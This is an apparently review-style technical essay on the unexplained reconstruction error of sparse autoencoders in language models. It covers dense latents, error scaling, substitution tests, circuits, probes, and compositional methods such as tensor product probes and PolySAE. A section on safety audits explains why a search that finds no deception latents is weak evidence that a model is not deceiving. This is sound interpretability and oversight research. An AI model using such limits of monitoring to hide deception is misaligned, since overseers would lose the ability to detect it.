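For example, if λ = 0.2 and b = 1, the random variation has a total variance of 1 however many directions it covers. The code keeps about 72% of that variance when it covers 4 directions, 15% when it covers 100, and only 0.04% when it covers 900. A signal of strength 1 along v₁ comes out at 0.9, so the code keeps 81% of its squared size. The penalty removes nearly all of the 900-dimensional variation because almost none of its coefficients are large enough to reduce the reconstruction error by more than they add to the penalty.

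Ma and colleagues call this model intentionally simplified and use it to motivate experiments on latents that seem to represent reasoning. Many of these latents responded to a few associated words. Across 22 combinations of language model, layer and dataset, inserting such words into text without any reasoning activated 45–90% of these latents. This is consistent with the simplified model, in which the SAE keeps the word and loses the richer variation that accompanies it, but the experiments did not test whether the reconstruction error contained that variation.

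If an SAE drops variation of this kind, its error is the part of the activation in those k − 1 dimensions. A linear map can pick out that part, so the dense component would show up as linear error. This could explain the linear error that seems to persist at any dictionary size, because adding latents doesn't make the individual coefficients larger.

SAEs do capture some dense signals. A few latents in most dictionaries are active on a large share of tokens, and researchers have often suspected that these are faults of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, calling a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activations, then trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned very few dense latents. When they instead removed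 the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The activations therefore contain a dense signal.

Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Because a latent can't be negative, an SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that takes both positive and negative values. Gao and colleagues had seen opposite pairs among the densest latents for GPT-2, but they thought one latent in the pair probably resulted from poor training and cancelled unwanted activity in the other. The removal experiment does not rule out this explanation for every pair.

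Sun and colleagues found roles for some of the dense latents. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. Others affect how uncertain the model is about the next token, or make next tokens that begin with a certain letter more likely. The meaning of one group depends on the text, like that of the ID vectors that models use to link people to places. In one passage, for example, a pair of latents distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, while in another the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference.

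To test this, Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent in a pair and had a language model judge which latent's example texts the output resembled. The verdict was "unclear" 2–5% of the time for the strongest pairs when the examples came from the same passage, but 53–80% of the time when they came from other passages. A dictionary can thus contain a latent for a dense signal even though the latent's example texts give little idea of what it means in a new text. The researchers say this does not establish a binding mechanism, and that the latents might instead represent something general that is hard to describe.

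Fewer than half of the dense latents could be explained. Some of the others may be noisy sums of sparse features. Even where the underlying signals are dense, the latents may span the right subspace without matching the directions the model uses, because training an SAE does little to separate signals that are nearly always active together.

Part of a dense signal may also remain in the error even when the SAE has a latent for it. The two densest latents that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 track position in the text and are active on about 40% and 35% of tokens. The SAE seems to drop these latents when they are weak, probably because it allows only k latents per token and others are stronger. On those tokens, it would not reconstruct the position signal. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a separate channel for dense signals, with few dimensions and no sparsity limit.

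### How far the trends can be extended

The claim that some error will never disappear is extrapolated from a fit to existing SAEs. Each point on the curve for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B is a single SAE, and Engels and colleagues say they assume the nonlinear FVU will stay constant at larger sizes. The nonlinear FVU already falls somewhat with SAE size in the other layers they examined, so the assumption looks safest in the two layers with the most SAEs to test.

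A few unusual tokens can also account for most of the reconstruction error. In layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) traces essentially all of the error to fewer than one token in 1,000. These tokens have massive activations, with vectors 10 to 100 times longer than those of other tokens, and the SAEs in that study reconstruct them badly. A regression on the total error in these layers would mostly describe those few tokens. Engels and colleagues partly avoided this problem by leaving out the start of each passage, but massive activations can also occur later.

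The levelling off could also be a very slow decline. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, the error on a curved feature with many dimensions falls only slowly as latents are added. Gao and colleagues measured the extreme case by training SAEs on Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions. With n latents, the error was proportional to n^(−0.04), compared with about n^(−0.26) for GPT-2 activations with the same number of dimensions. Ten times as many latents would reduce the error by 45% at the GPT-2 rate but only 9% at the rate for noise. If a component of GPT-4's activations behaved like this noise, a million times as many latents would still leave about 58% of the error on that component, and the error would look almost constant over the range of sizes that anyone has trained.

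## Does the unexplained part affect what the model does?

The effect of a reconstruction error on the model's output depends on how later layers use the directions it lies in, as well as on its size, so a small error might do more harm than a large one. To test the effect, researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace the activation x at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction x̂ at every token, and let the later layers continue as usual. If the predictions stay the same, they didn't depend on what the SAE left out.

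### The substitution test

The usual measure is how much cross-entropy loss rises after the substitution. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

A model's predictions can change without changing the loss. Suppose a model gives 50% to the correct word, 40% to a second word and 10% to a third. After the substitution it gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. The loss is 0.69 both times because it depends only on the probability of the correct word. Researchers therefore also use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P ln(P/Q), which compares the whole original distribution P with the new distribution Q. Here it is 0.42, and it would be zero if the two distributions were the same.

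A rise in loss is hard to judge without a scale. One common score compares it with the damage from setting the activation to zero:

score = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

Gao and colleagues tested their SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it scored 98.2%. This score uses zeroing the residual stream as its baseline, which damages predictions so badly that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. The team preferred to measure the compute needed to train a model with the same loss. With the SAE in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

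Both figures can be true because language models improve so slowly with compute that a small rise in loss is equivalent to a large cut in training compute. To use invented numbers, suppose that loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05). A model with a loss of 2 would then have had a loss of 2.24 with a tenth of the compute. If zeroing the activation raises the loss to 14, an SAE that raises it to 2.24 scores 98%. The 10% figure therefore doesn't mean that the SAE discards nine-tenths of what GPT-4 learned. It also comes from replacing the activations at a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the network.

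The squared error predicts the rise in the model's loss only under some conditions. When Gao and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary and kept the number of active latents fixed, the rise in loss followed a power law in the squared error. This relationship could fail when they changed the number of active latents in an SAE they had already trained. SAEs of different designs also raised the loss by different amounts at the same squared error.

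Part of the rise in loss may occur because the SAE's reconstruction is an unfamiliar input to the later layers. Engels (2025), in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, froze SAEs and trained the surrounding language model to work with them, which removed 30–55% of the rise in loss. The later layers may have learned to use the reconstruction better, or the earlier layers may have learned to encode information in a form that the SAE keeps. Either way, the original rise in loss doesn't directly measure how much information the SAE can never capture.

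*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (Anders and Bloom, 2024) lists other possible reasons why models do worse on reconstructions. The SAEs may be badly trained or allow too few active latents, part of the signal may be dense, or the assumptions behind SAEs may be wrong in some way. The substitution test alone can't distinguish between these, because each would raise the loss.

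The test also averages the loss over tokens, so losing a relation can have very little effect on the result. For example, a model might assign probability 1 to the city Bob lives in, but split its probability evenly between that city and another when it runs on the reconstruction. The loss on that token rises by ln 2, or 0.69. If one token in 1,000 depends on a relation like this, the average loss rises by only 0.0007, compared with 0.24 in the invented example above.

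### Are the errors unusually harmful?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared SAE errors in GPT-2 small with random errors of the same length. In the residual stream, the SAE errors changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random ones, measured by KL divergence. If SAE errors are in particularly damaging directions, reducing the squared error further might not make reconstructions more faithful to the model.

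The random errors in this comparison were equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose only a tenth of the 768 dimensions affect the predictions. A random error then has about a tenth of its squared length in those dimensions. An SAE error of the same length that lies entirely within them has about ten times as much there, and this would not be unusual for an error made of the model's own features.

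Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore looked for a more realistic baseline. Earlier researchers had moved an activation x towards another activation y, along y − x. This direction subtracts some of the original activation, which turned out to have a large effect of its own. Lee and Heimersheim instead used

d = x₁ − x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are either two activations from elsewhere in the data or two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They then moved x along d by the length of the SAE's error.

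On about 2 million tokens, these movements generally changed the predictions by an amount closer to the effect of the SAE's errors. At layer 6, the effects were nearly equal for SAEs of different sparsity. Lee and Heimersheim report considerable variation between layers and leave it unexplained, so Engels and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that the excess harm disappears with the new baseline. Lee and Heimersheim's experiments also cover only GPT-2 small.

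Even if the excess disappears completely, the errors are still harmful. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the difference between two activations is

x₁ − x₂ = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)vᵢ

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the strengths of feature i in each. The new baseline therefore changes the strengths of real features by arbitrary amounts. An SAE error with the same effect is about as damaging as adding the difference between two unrelated pieces of text, scaled to the same length.

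Engels and colleagues also tested how each part of the error affects the loss. They had divided the error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder, the nonlinear error. They added each part back to the reconstruction separately and measured how much of the rise in loss this removed. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the amount removed was roughly proportional to the part's size, though the linear part may have contributed slightly more than expected. The nonlinear error therefore affects the model's output, even though it seems to contain fewer missing features than the linear part. The proportion is an average, so it doesn't show whether the two parts matter for different kinds of text.

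End-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions, can have a large squared error while barely changing the output. Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along the error directions of such SAEs. The predictions changed little up to a distance of around 50, then changed sharply. For comparison, two real activations were about 82 apart on average. The researchers had expected the latents of these SAEs to influence the output more than those of ordinary SAEs, but did not find this. An end-to-end SAE can also preserve the output by making later layers use a different computational path, in which case a low loss doesn't show that the SAE has found the features the model normally uses.

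Some of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries combine both aims. McDougall and colleagues first trained them on squared error (MSE), then finetuned a few of them on

L = (MSE + αβ·KL) / (1 + β), with α = MSE / KL

α is treated as a constant when updating the SAE, so a 1% reduction in the KL divergence counts β times as much as a 1% reduction in the squared error, whatever the units of either. The finetuning therefore favors keeping a small signal that determines an answer, if that answer comes up often enough in the finetuning text to affect the average.

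Combining the right latents may not be enough to produce an activation that affects the model as a real one does. GPT-2's real activations sit on plateaus, where small changes hardly affect the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) built artificial activations by adding up latents. The model responded more normally when these activations matched the statistics and geometry of real combinations of latents, but they still lacked the plateaus. The paper concludes that real activations are more than "bags of SAE latents". The difference could reflect relations between features, as in the duck and capybara example, but the experiment doesn't identify what is missing.

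### Error terms in circuits

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for one behaviour, such as adding two numbers. Researchers who build circuits from latents have to decide what to do with the reconstruction error. If they simply drop it, they are studying a damaged model. Most therefore write the activation as

x = x̂ + e

and keep the error e as a separate term. The model's output is then exactly the same as before. The researchers can remove latents from x̂ one at a time, but they don't know what e represents.

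Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this with Gemma 2 2B, using a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents after each of the 26 layers. They compared a normal prompt with an altered one that has a different answer, and scored each latent by

score = (activation on altered prompt − activation on normal prompt) × gradient

where the gradient is the estimated effect of a small change in that latent on the probability of the correct answer, averaged over several points between the two prompts. The latents with the largest scores form the circuit for that prompt.

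On the prompts for Li and Subramani's six tasks, the share of variance left in the error ranged from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22. The latents they could put in a circuit therefore accounted for less than half of the variance at layer 22. These percentages don't measure how much of the computation runs through the error, because a small part of the variance may determine the answer and a large part may have no effect on it.

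Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, provide a measure closer to the share of computation. They trace weighted paths from the input to the output, and some of these paths pass through errors. Suppose latents add 3 to the score of the correct word and an error adds 1. Then a quarter of the effect runs through the error, whether the error accounts for 1% of the variance or 50%.

These weights are easier to calculate with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reproduces what an MLP block does to its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. McDougall and colleagues explain that with attention patterns frozen, the direct connections between the latents of two transcoders are linear, so each one has a definite weight. Freezing attention is a drawback when studying binding, though. In the experiments on beliefs about drinks, the model used attention to find the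 right drink by comparing ordering IDs. A graph with frozen attention could show that the word "coffee" came from a particular token, but not why the model attended to that token. So even if only a small share of a graph's paths pass through errors, the graph may still not explain the relation.

The way Li and Subramani handle the error can also hide a latent's importance. They compute e on the normal prompt and keep it fixed while they remove latents. If the error contains a copy of a removed latent's information, the model can still use that copy, and the latent will seem unnecessary.

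Their results on the task with Mary and John show that the error isn't always enough to do this. When they removed the 256 latents that appeared in the circuits of at least half the prompts, the model still answered every prompt correctly. When they instead removed the top 10% of latents for each prompt, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 even though the errors were unchanged, which made the name at least 160,000 times less likely.

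Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. This variation is expected if the latents represent particular names, and it doesn't require a mechanism like binding IDs. Someone who averages over prompts to look for one latent that always means "the person who receives the drink" could therefore miss the latents that select the name. The test is also coarse, because removing the top 10% means removing more than 1,000 latents across all layers at once, which may disrupt the model in other ways.

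Removing a latent can harm a model for reasons unrelated to the latent's apparent meaning. In GPT-2, removing one latent can raise perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 17%. Delisle and Tan split the contributions of the latents whose removal did the most damage into a part along the dominant direction created by massive activations and a part perpendicular to it. Removing only the perpendicular part caused 88–100% of the damage in four models. This fits their explanation that these latents cancel each other's perpendicular parts. A circuit built from the latents that are most damaging to remove could therefore include some that mainly correct other latents.

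Circuits made of latents do have the advantage of being smaller than circuits made of neurons. In Li and Subramani's experiments, they averaged 226 latents, compared with 2,242 neurons, and were about as specific to their tasks. They were only slightly more consistent across prompts. On average, latents that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts made up 17% of each prompt's circuit, compared with 9% for neurons. Dictionaries four times as large did not increase this consistency on the three tasks tested.

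### Sparse autoencoders against probes

Someone who wants to detect a known property, such as whether a text is about medicine, can train a linear probe on the activations or on the SAE's latents. The comparison bears directly on dark matter, because the output of a probe u on the full activation splits into

u·x = u·x̂ + u·e

The reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of latents plus an offset, so a linear probe on the latents can reproduce u·x̂ exactly. It can reproduce u·e only if the latents happen to predict it. In the earlier example, an SAE replaced two binding IDs with their midpoint. The difference between the IDs is then entirely in u·e, so no linear probe on that token's latents could recover it from the reconstruction.

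The latents should have an advantage when labels are scarce. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries, and a probe must learn a weight for each. If one latent already matches the property, a researcher needs only enough examples to identify that latent and choose a threshold. If the latent also matches a real feature of the network, the probe might work better on new kinds of text, where a probe on raw activations could fail because it had learned an accidental pattern in its training data.

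Engels's thesis compares probes on SAE latents with probes on x for data efficiency and generalization, and reports negative results for SAEs. He takes this as a sign that SAEs may not capture the concepts that language models use. There are at least two possible causes. The SAE may have lost the relevant information, or it may have kept it but spread it over many latents through splitting and absorption. Training a third probe on the SAE's reconstruction, x̂, would help to distinguish these causes. If that probe did as well as the one on x, the information would have survived reconstruction, and the problem would lie in how the latents divide it.

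Gao and colleagues had obtained a more favourable result with a different comparison. For each of 61 classification datasets, they found the single latent that best predicted the label. In GPT-2 small, these latents did substantially better than the best single entries of the residual stream. But a property can have a clear direction without lining up with any one entry, so the best single entry is a much weaker baseline than a probe that uses all the entries. The two results are compatible because an SAE can provide better units than raw neurons or entries and still be no better than a trained probe for a property the researcher can name.

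Google DeepMind has reduced its work on the method without abandoning it. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues say that the team has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", but they also release a new collection of such tools. They acknowledge that good dictionaries take more resources to train than probes do. They say they were encouraged by the quality of open research based on the previous collection, and hope the new one will help with problems such as jailbreaks and explanations that don't reflect a model's actual reasoning.

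Defenders of SAEs can reply that detecting a known concept is the wrong test. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends SAEs for finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for, which a probe can't do. The study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku supports this view, since a dictionary helped there after probes and swaps had achieved little.

That reply is reasonable, but it makes the missing features more important. Researchers who already have labels can use a probe to find what the dictionary misses, but if they don't know what to look for, they may have no other way to discover the omission.

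### What a missing latent means for a safety audit

A safety audit checks whether a model has harmful tendencies that its ordinary outputs don't reveal. Google DeepMind presents Gemma Scope 2 as a way to trace potential risks through a model. An auditor might search a dictionary for latents related to deception, find none that are active, and report that the model isn't representing deception. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the search would detect deception when the model is representing it.

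Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model represents the concept, and let r be the probability that the search finds a representation that exists. If the search never gives a false alarm, the probability after finding nothing is

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

Starting from p = 50%, a search with r = 99% that found nothing would reduce the probability to 1%. With r = 60%, the share of London boroughs for which Anthropic's largest SAE had latents, it would fall to 29%. With r = 10%, it would fall only to 47%, so the auditor would have learned almost nothing. Nobody has measured r for deception, and it may differ from the figure for boroughs.

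A model trained on novels and news probably represents deception in general, and a dictionary may well have a latent for it. But an auditor wants to know something narrower, such as whether the model is now hiding something from its user. The latent might be active because the user is lying or because the text is a crime story. As in the J-lens study, the same concepts can be active whether the deceiver is the model or the user. Finding the latent is therefore also weak evidence of wrongdoing unless the auditor can tell who is deceiving whom.

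The latents a dictionary learns also depend on its training text. McDougall and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the kind of text used to train Gemma 3, then finetuned versions for the chat models on those models' replies to prompts from two public conversation datasets. A dictionary trained this way might have no latent for something a model does only during a long task with tools, even if that behaviour has a clear direction. Latents for related concepts might not activate either, just as Anthropic's latent for brain science did not activate on most of the relevant passages.

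Probes avoid some of these problems, but an auditor needs examples of the behaviour to train them. Examples of a model pretending to deceive on request may differ from real deception, and a probe trained on them can learn to detect differences between the prompts instead. An SAE search doesn't need such examples and can suggest concepts the auditor had not considered, so it is more useful for finding possible problems than for ruling them out. The auditor can then test the suggested concepts with new prompts and interventions.

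Auditors can make a negative result more informative by running the substitution test on the behaviour rather than on average loss. Suppose a model gives a false answer in a particular situation. If it still gives that answer when x̂ replaces x at every token, the latents at that layer contain enough information to produce it, so the auditor can look for the cause among them. If the answer changes, the error may contain something the behaviour depends on. A control with an equally large, realistic disturbance would help rule out the possibility that any change to the activation would have had the same effect.

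This check works only for behaviour that the auditor has already seen. It also can't show that a latent for "deception" exists, because the latents may contain only the facts that later layers use to compute the false answer.

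## Which methods look for combinations of features?

Each latent in an SAE contributes to the reconstruction along a fixed direction, regardless of which other latents are active. Several newer methods drop this restriction. Some fit a formula with explicit roles and fillers, while others multiply latents or parts of the activation. The case for using these methods depends partly on how well an ordinary list of latents works when concepts combine.

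### From "shovel" to "yellow shovel"

If latents stood for independent properties, "yellow shovel" should activate the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 sequences of phrases. Each sequence started with a bare noun, in a sentence such as "This is a shovel", and then put up to five compatible adjectives in front of it. At the noun's own tokens, the researchers measured

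lost-latent rate = (latents active only for the bare noun) / (all latents active for the bare noun)

If "shovel" activates 50 latents and only 30 remain active in "yellow shovel", the rate is 40%. The measured rates were typically between 20% and 60%. They rose as the researchers added adjectives, and often rose in later layers too. The pattern was broadly the same in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

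SAEs can do better than this on artificial data. When the researchers built activations from known directions, wide enough SAEs represented two features together with almost the same latents they used for the two separately.

Some of the loss could come from the SAE's design. An SAE that always keeps the same number of latents active has to drop one for every one it adds, so the test is fair only to designs without that limit. Absorption could also cause losses, if a specific latent takes over from the one for "shovel". But SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed similar trends, and Bolik and colleagues argue that interference between overlapping directions doesn't adequately explain the losses either. In the middle layers of their smallest model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer. At the noun, most of these latents had fallen to around zero, and few had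 the strongly negative inputs that would suggest suppression.

These results are consistent with the formula x = Σ aᵢvᵢ, since the sum could be exact for both phrases, with different strengths in each. The two nouns also appear in different contexts, one after "a" and the other after an adjective, so a latent that tracks such context should change. But the experiment is evidence against reading active latents as a list of properties that only grows as a description gets longer.

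### Roles and fillers

A description of who does what needs roles as well as properties. A tensor product representation uses Smolensky's outer products for this, adding up one for each role vector r and its filler vector f:

B = Σ rᵢ ⊗ fᵢ

Take two roles and two animals:

r_top = (1, 0), r_under = (0, 1)

f_duck = (0.8, 0.6), f_capybara = (0.6, −0.8)

For a duck on a capybara, the first row of B is (0.8, 0.6) and the second is (0.6, −0.8). For a capybara on a duck, the rows change places. To find out which animal is on top, multiply B by r_top, which picks out the first row, then take the inner product with each animal:

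r_topᵀ B f_duck = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1

r_topᵀ B f_capybara = 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0

A trained network has no visible table like this, so a tensor product probe has to use labelled examples to learn the role vectors, the filler vectors, and a linear map from the activation to B.

### The Othello board

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg trained such probes on an eight-layer transformer that had learned Othello from 20 million lists of moves. Each of the board's 64 squares is empty, holds a piece of the player whose turn it is, or holds an opponent's piece. Ordinary linear probes use a separate direction for each combination of square and state, or 192 in all. They predict the board state with 99% accuracy and have 98,304 weights, 512 for each direction.

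The tensor product probe treats squares as roles and the three states, called colours, as fillers. It maps the activation to a 52 × 2 table, B. Each square has a vector r of 52 numbers, each colour has a vector f of two, and rᵀBf scores each combination. The probe also reached 99% accuracy, with 56,582 weights. Multiplying its parts together gives one direction per combination of square and colour, and these closely matched the 192 directions from the ordinary probes. This showed that the directions could share a smaller set of parts, but the new probe found no features that the ordinary ones had missed.

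However, the tensor product probe saves fewer weights than it appears to. Only the differences between a square's three scores affect the predicted probabilities, so an ordinary probe could use one fewer direction per square and make the same predictions. It would then have 128 directions and 65,536 weights, and the tensor product probe has only 14% fewer weights than that. As a control, the researchers compressed the ordinary probes to the same number of weights as the tensor product probe without using squares and colours, and accuracy fell to 85%. But this compressed version could use only 80 numbers from each activation, while the 52 × 2 table holds 104.

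High accuracy doesn't establish shared structure either. The researchers also made artificial activations in which every combination of square and colour had its own random direction. A tensor product probe trained on these activations also reached 99% accuracy, although the directions shared no structure.

The square vectors are better evidence. For the Othello model, about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% for the artificial activations. Some of this structure must come from the model, because the probe and the game's statistics account for less than half of it.

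The researchers also edited the board inside the model. To change the colour of one square, they calculated

ΔB = r_square ⊗ (f_new − f_old)

and converted this change back into a change to the activation. They then compared the moves the model predicted with the legal moves on the edited board. There were almost no errors, even after edits to several squares. Edits along the ordinary probe directions worked just as well, so this test shows that the model uses the information without favouring either description of it.

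Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg don't claim that the model itself stores the board as a tensor product. They also acknowledge that researchers must know in advance what structure to look for. For Othello, that means a list of squares, a list of colours and the correct board after every move, all of which come from the game's rules.

### Choosing between roles

When the rules don't supply the roles, researchers can propose several sets of roles, fit the tensor product formula once for each set, and compare the results. McCoy, Linzen, Dunbar and Smolensky introduced this method for recurrent networks, and McCoy and colleagues extended it to the language models in which they found role-and-filler structure.

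One test used ten recurrent networks trained to reverse lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the networks produced the correct list from the formula's output at least 99.98% of the time. Positions counted from the right worked nearly as well, but positions counted from the left worked badly. This makes sense because a reversed list starts with the last letter. Roles based on a letter's two neighbours also worked less well than positions counted from both ends, although there are 729 of them instead of 21. A formula that gave every letter the same role worked well for networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, since the input order doesn't matter for that task.

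A good fit doesn't identify the network's roles exactly. Positions counted from both ends include positions counted from the left, so the formula can fit well even if it contains distinctions that the network doesn't make. With suitable vectors and a suitable linear map, all the major vector symbolic architectures are also special cases of the formula, so a good fit doesn't show which of them a network resembles.

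The formula makes a strong prediction about addition. With roles that count from the left, the encodings of lists must satisfy

E(QMZ) − E(QS) + E(VS) = E(VMZ)

because subtracting QS and adding VS replaces Q with V in first place and leaves everything else alone. This is a form of the additive assumption, but the things that add up are pairs such as "Q in first place". McCoy and colleagues used the same idea to edit real activations. In GPT-OSS-20b, for example, they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object from "The economists stopped the polite tourists" and added it as a description of the subject. The model should then behave as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, the model gave the intended output 90% of the time on average.

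When the researchers changed only the activations of the word they were editing, they could still replace that word almost as reliably, but moving a word to a new role worked much less well. Information about roles therefore seems to be spread across the tokens that follow, and an SAE that processes one token at a time would capture only part of it.

Some of the variance that the formula leaves out may not be useful information. When McCoy and colleagues tried their full-stop decoder on complex sentences, it recovered 71% of them from GPT-OSS's real activations at a middle layer, but 96% from the formula's approximations. They conclude that the real activations follow the formula imperfectly, and that removing the deviations makes the sentence easier to decode. The deviations could still matter for something other than recovering the words.

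Some of the roles the researchers had to supply were very specific, such as "second letter in the list that is the value of x". They supplied the roles so they could study how networks represent structure without also having to discover which roles the networks use. They cite Soulos and colleagues (2020), whose method learned the roles itself, for recurrent networks on an artificial task.

### Multiplying latents

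PolySAE starts from an ordinary SAE and needs no list of roles. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual encoder, so each latent still responds to one direction. They change the decoder by adding products of latents:

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢvᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼpᵢⱼ + Σ zᵢzⱼzₖqᵢⱼₖ

The first sum is the ordinary reconstruction. The direction pᵢⱼ appears only when latents i and j are both active, and qᵢⱼₖ only when i, j and k are all active. In one of the paper's examples, latents for "star" and "coffee" are active on "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE must either use a separate latent for Starbucks or add the two directions, which gives the same result as for a text that mentions a star and some coffee. PolySAE can add a third direction for the pair.

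With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs, far too many to learn a separate direction for each. PolySAE builds all the pair directions from a small shared set of directions, typically 64. This adds about 3% to the number of parameters for GPT-2. Designers must choose the size of the shared set and the largest number of latents that can interact, but they don't need labels.

The products can't represent order, though, because zᵢzⱼ equals zⱼzᵢ. If the same "duck" and "capybara" latents are active in both pictures, PolySAE adds the same pair direction whichever animal is on top. It could tell the pictures apart only if it had separate latents for "duck on top" and "duck underneath". PolySAE is therefore better suited to representing rare combinations of common features, such as "inspiring architecture", than to representing which animal is on top.

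Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAEs with ordinary SAEs in 12 settings, combining four language models with three ways of limiting the number of active latents. For six classification tasks, such as identifying a text's topic or language, they chose the latent whose average activation differed most between two classes and used it to predict the class. PolySAE's F1 score was about 8 percentage points higher on average. The table shows the results for the design that keeps the 64 largest latents. Its scores for five latents are the scores for one latent plus the reported gains.

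| Model | Squared error: SAE / PolySAE | F1, one latent: SAE / PolySAE | F1, five latents: SAE / PolySAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.52 / 0.55 | 67.1 / 77.9 | 82.3 / 84.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 / 0.04 | 71.2 / 77.0 | 81.4 / 86.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.23 / 0.23 | 75.9 / 81.9 | 86.1 / 88.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59 / 1.65 | 67.7 / 68.4 | 84.6 / 77.6 |

PolySAE's average lead over all 12 settings shrinks to about 5.5 points with five latents, and PolySAE falls behind in one of the Gemma settings. Part of its advantage with one latent therefore comes from combining information in that latent that an ordinary SAE spreads over several.

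Overall, PolySAEs did not reconstruct activations better than ordinary SAEs. Their squared error was higher in seven of the 12 settings, the same in two and lower in three, and the differences were small. Replacing the model's activations with either kind of reconstruction harmed its predictions almost equally. But a PolySAE with its products set to zero is an ordinary SAE, so with perfect training it should never do worse on its training data. If multiplied features made up a large share of the variance that SAEs leave unexplained, we would expect PolySAEs to have clearly lower error.

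Several things could explain why it didn't. Ordinary SAEs may already have latents for the most common combinations, so that PolySAE only divides up the same information differently. The combinations may account for little variance even if the model depends on them, as might be true of binding IDs. Or 64 shared directions may be too few, or training may not find the best use for them. In any of these cases, the higher F1 scores are evidence of more convenient latents, but they don't show that PolySAE has recovered dark matter in the sense of unexplained variance.

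Koromilas and colleagues argue that the products capture real composition because their weights hardly depend on how often latents occur together. For GPT-2, the correlation between a pair's interaction weight and its co-occurrence was 0.06, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of an ordinary SAE's latents. But covariance measures how latents vary together, so it should track co-occurrence closely. The interaction weights come from the decoder alone, and random weights would also have a correlation near zero. The result makes it unlikely that PolySAE merely records common pairs, but it doesn't show what the weights represent.

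The researchers also used a language model to rate how well each of 70,000 of the stronger interactions matched a concept combining its two parts. About 12% scored above 0.9. This figure is hard to interpret without the rate for randomly chosen pairs, because a language model may rate many unrelated pairs as plausible compounds.

In a steering test, the researchers added the directions of two latents to GPT-2's activations. With the latents for Canada and oil, the model completed a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL" when they used PolySAE's directions and "Trans Mountain" when they used an ordinary SAE's. PolySAE did better on 21 of 27 such concepts. The test used only vᵢ + vⱼ, without the pair direction pᵢⱼ, so it suggests that training with products improves the individual latents' directions but doesn't test whether the model uses the products.

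### Squaring the activation

Bilinear autoencoders introduce multiplication earlier, when they read the activation. In Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, each latent has the form

z = xᵀWx

where W is a table of weights for products of the activation's entries. The simplest latents compute the square of an inner product, (w·x)². Composite latents add or subtract several such squares. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the table of all products, xxᵀ, from these latents.

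The circle of weekdays shows what this can do. From a weekday's contribution to the activation, a(cos θ · u₁ + sin θ · u₂), a composite latent can compute

(u₁·x)² + (u₂·x)² = a²cos²θ + a²sin²θ = a²

The latent responds equally to every day of the week, so one latent covers the whole circle, where an ordinary SAE would need several. A researcher can't tell the day from the latent's value, but can find it by projecting the activation onto the plane defined by the latent's weights and measuring the angle.

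Products can also capture a relation that no linear probe can read. Suppose the activation has a value of +1 or −1 along each of two perpendicular directions. The product of these values is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, which is exactly the XOR of the two bits. A composite latent can compute this product because it is the difference of two squares:

pq = ((p + q)² − (p − q)²) / 4

PolySAE can't do this with a single latent because its encoder is linear, although its latents are easier to interpret for the same reason.

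Squaring loses the sign of a direction. If a duck gives an activation of +1 along a direction w and a frog gives −1, (w·x)² is the same for both. Dooms and colleagues see this as an advantage when the two signs represent one concept, because an ordinary SAE needs two latents to capture it. But when the signs represent unrelated features, a simple squared latent merges them.

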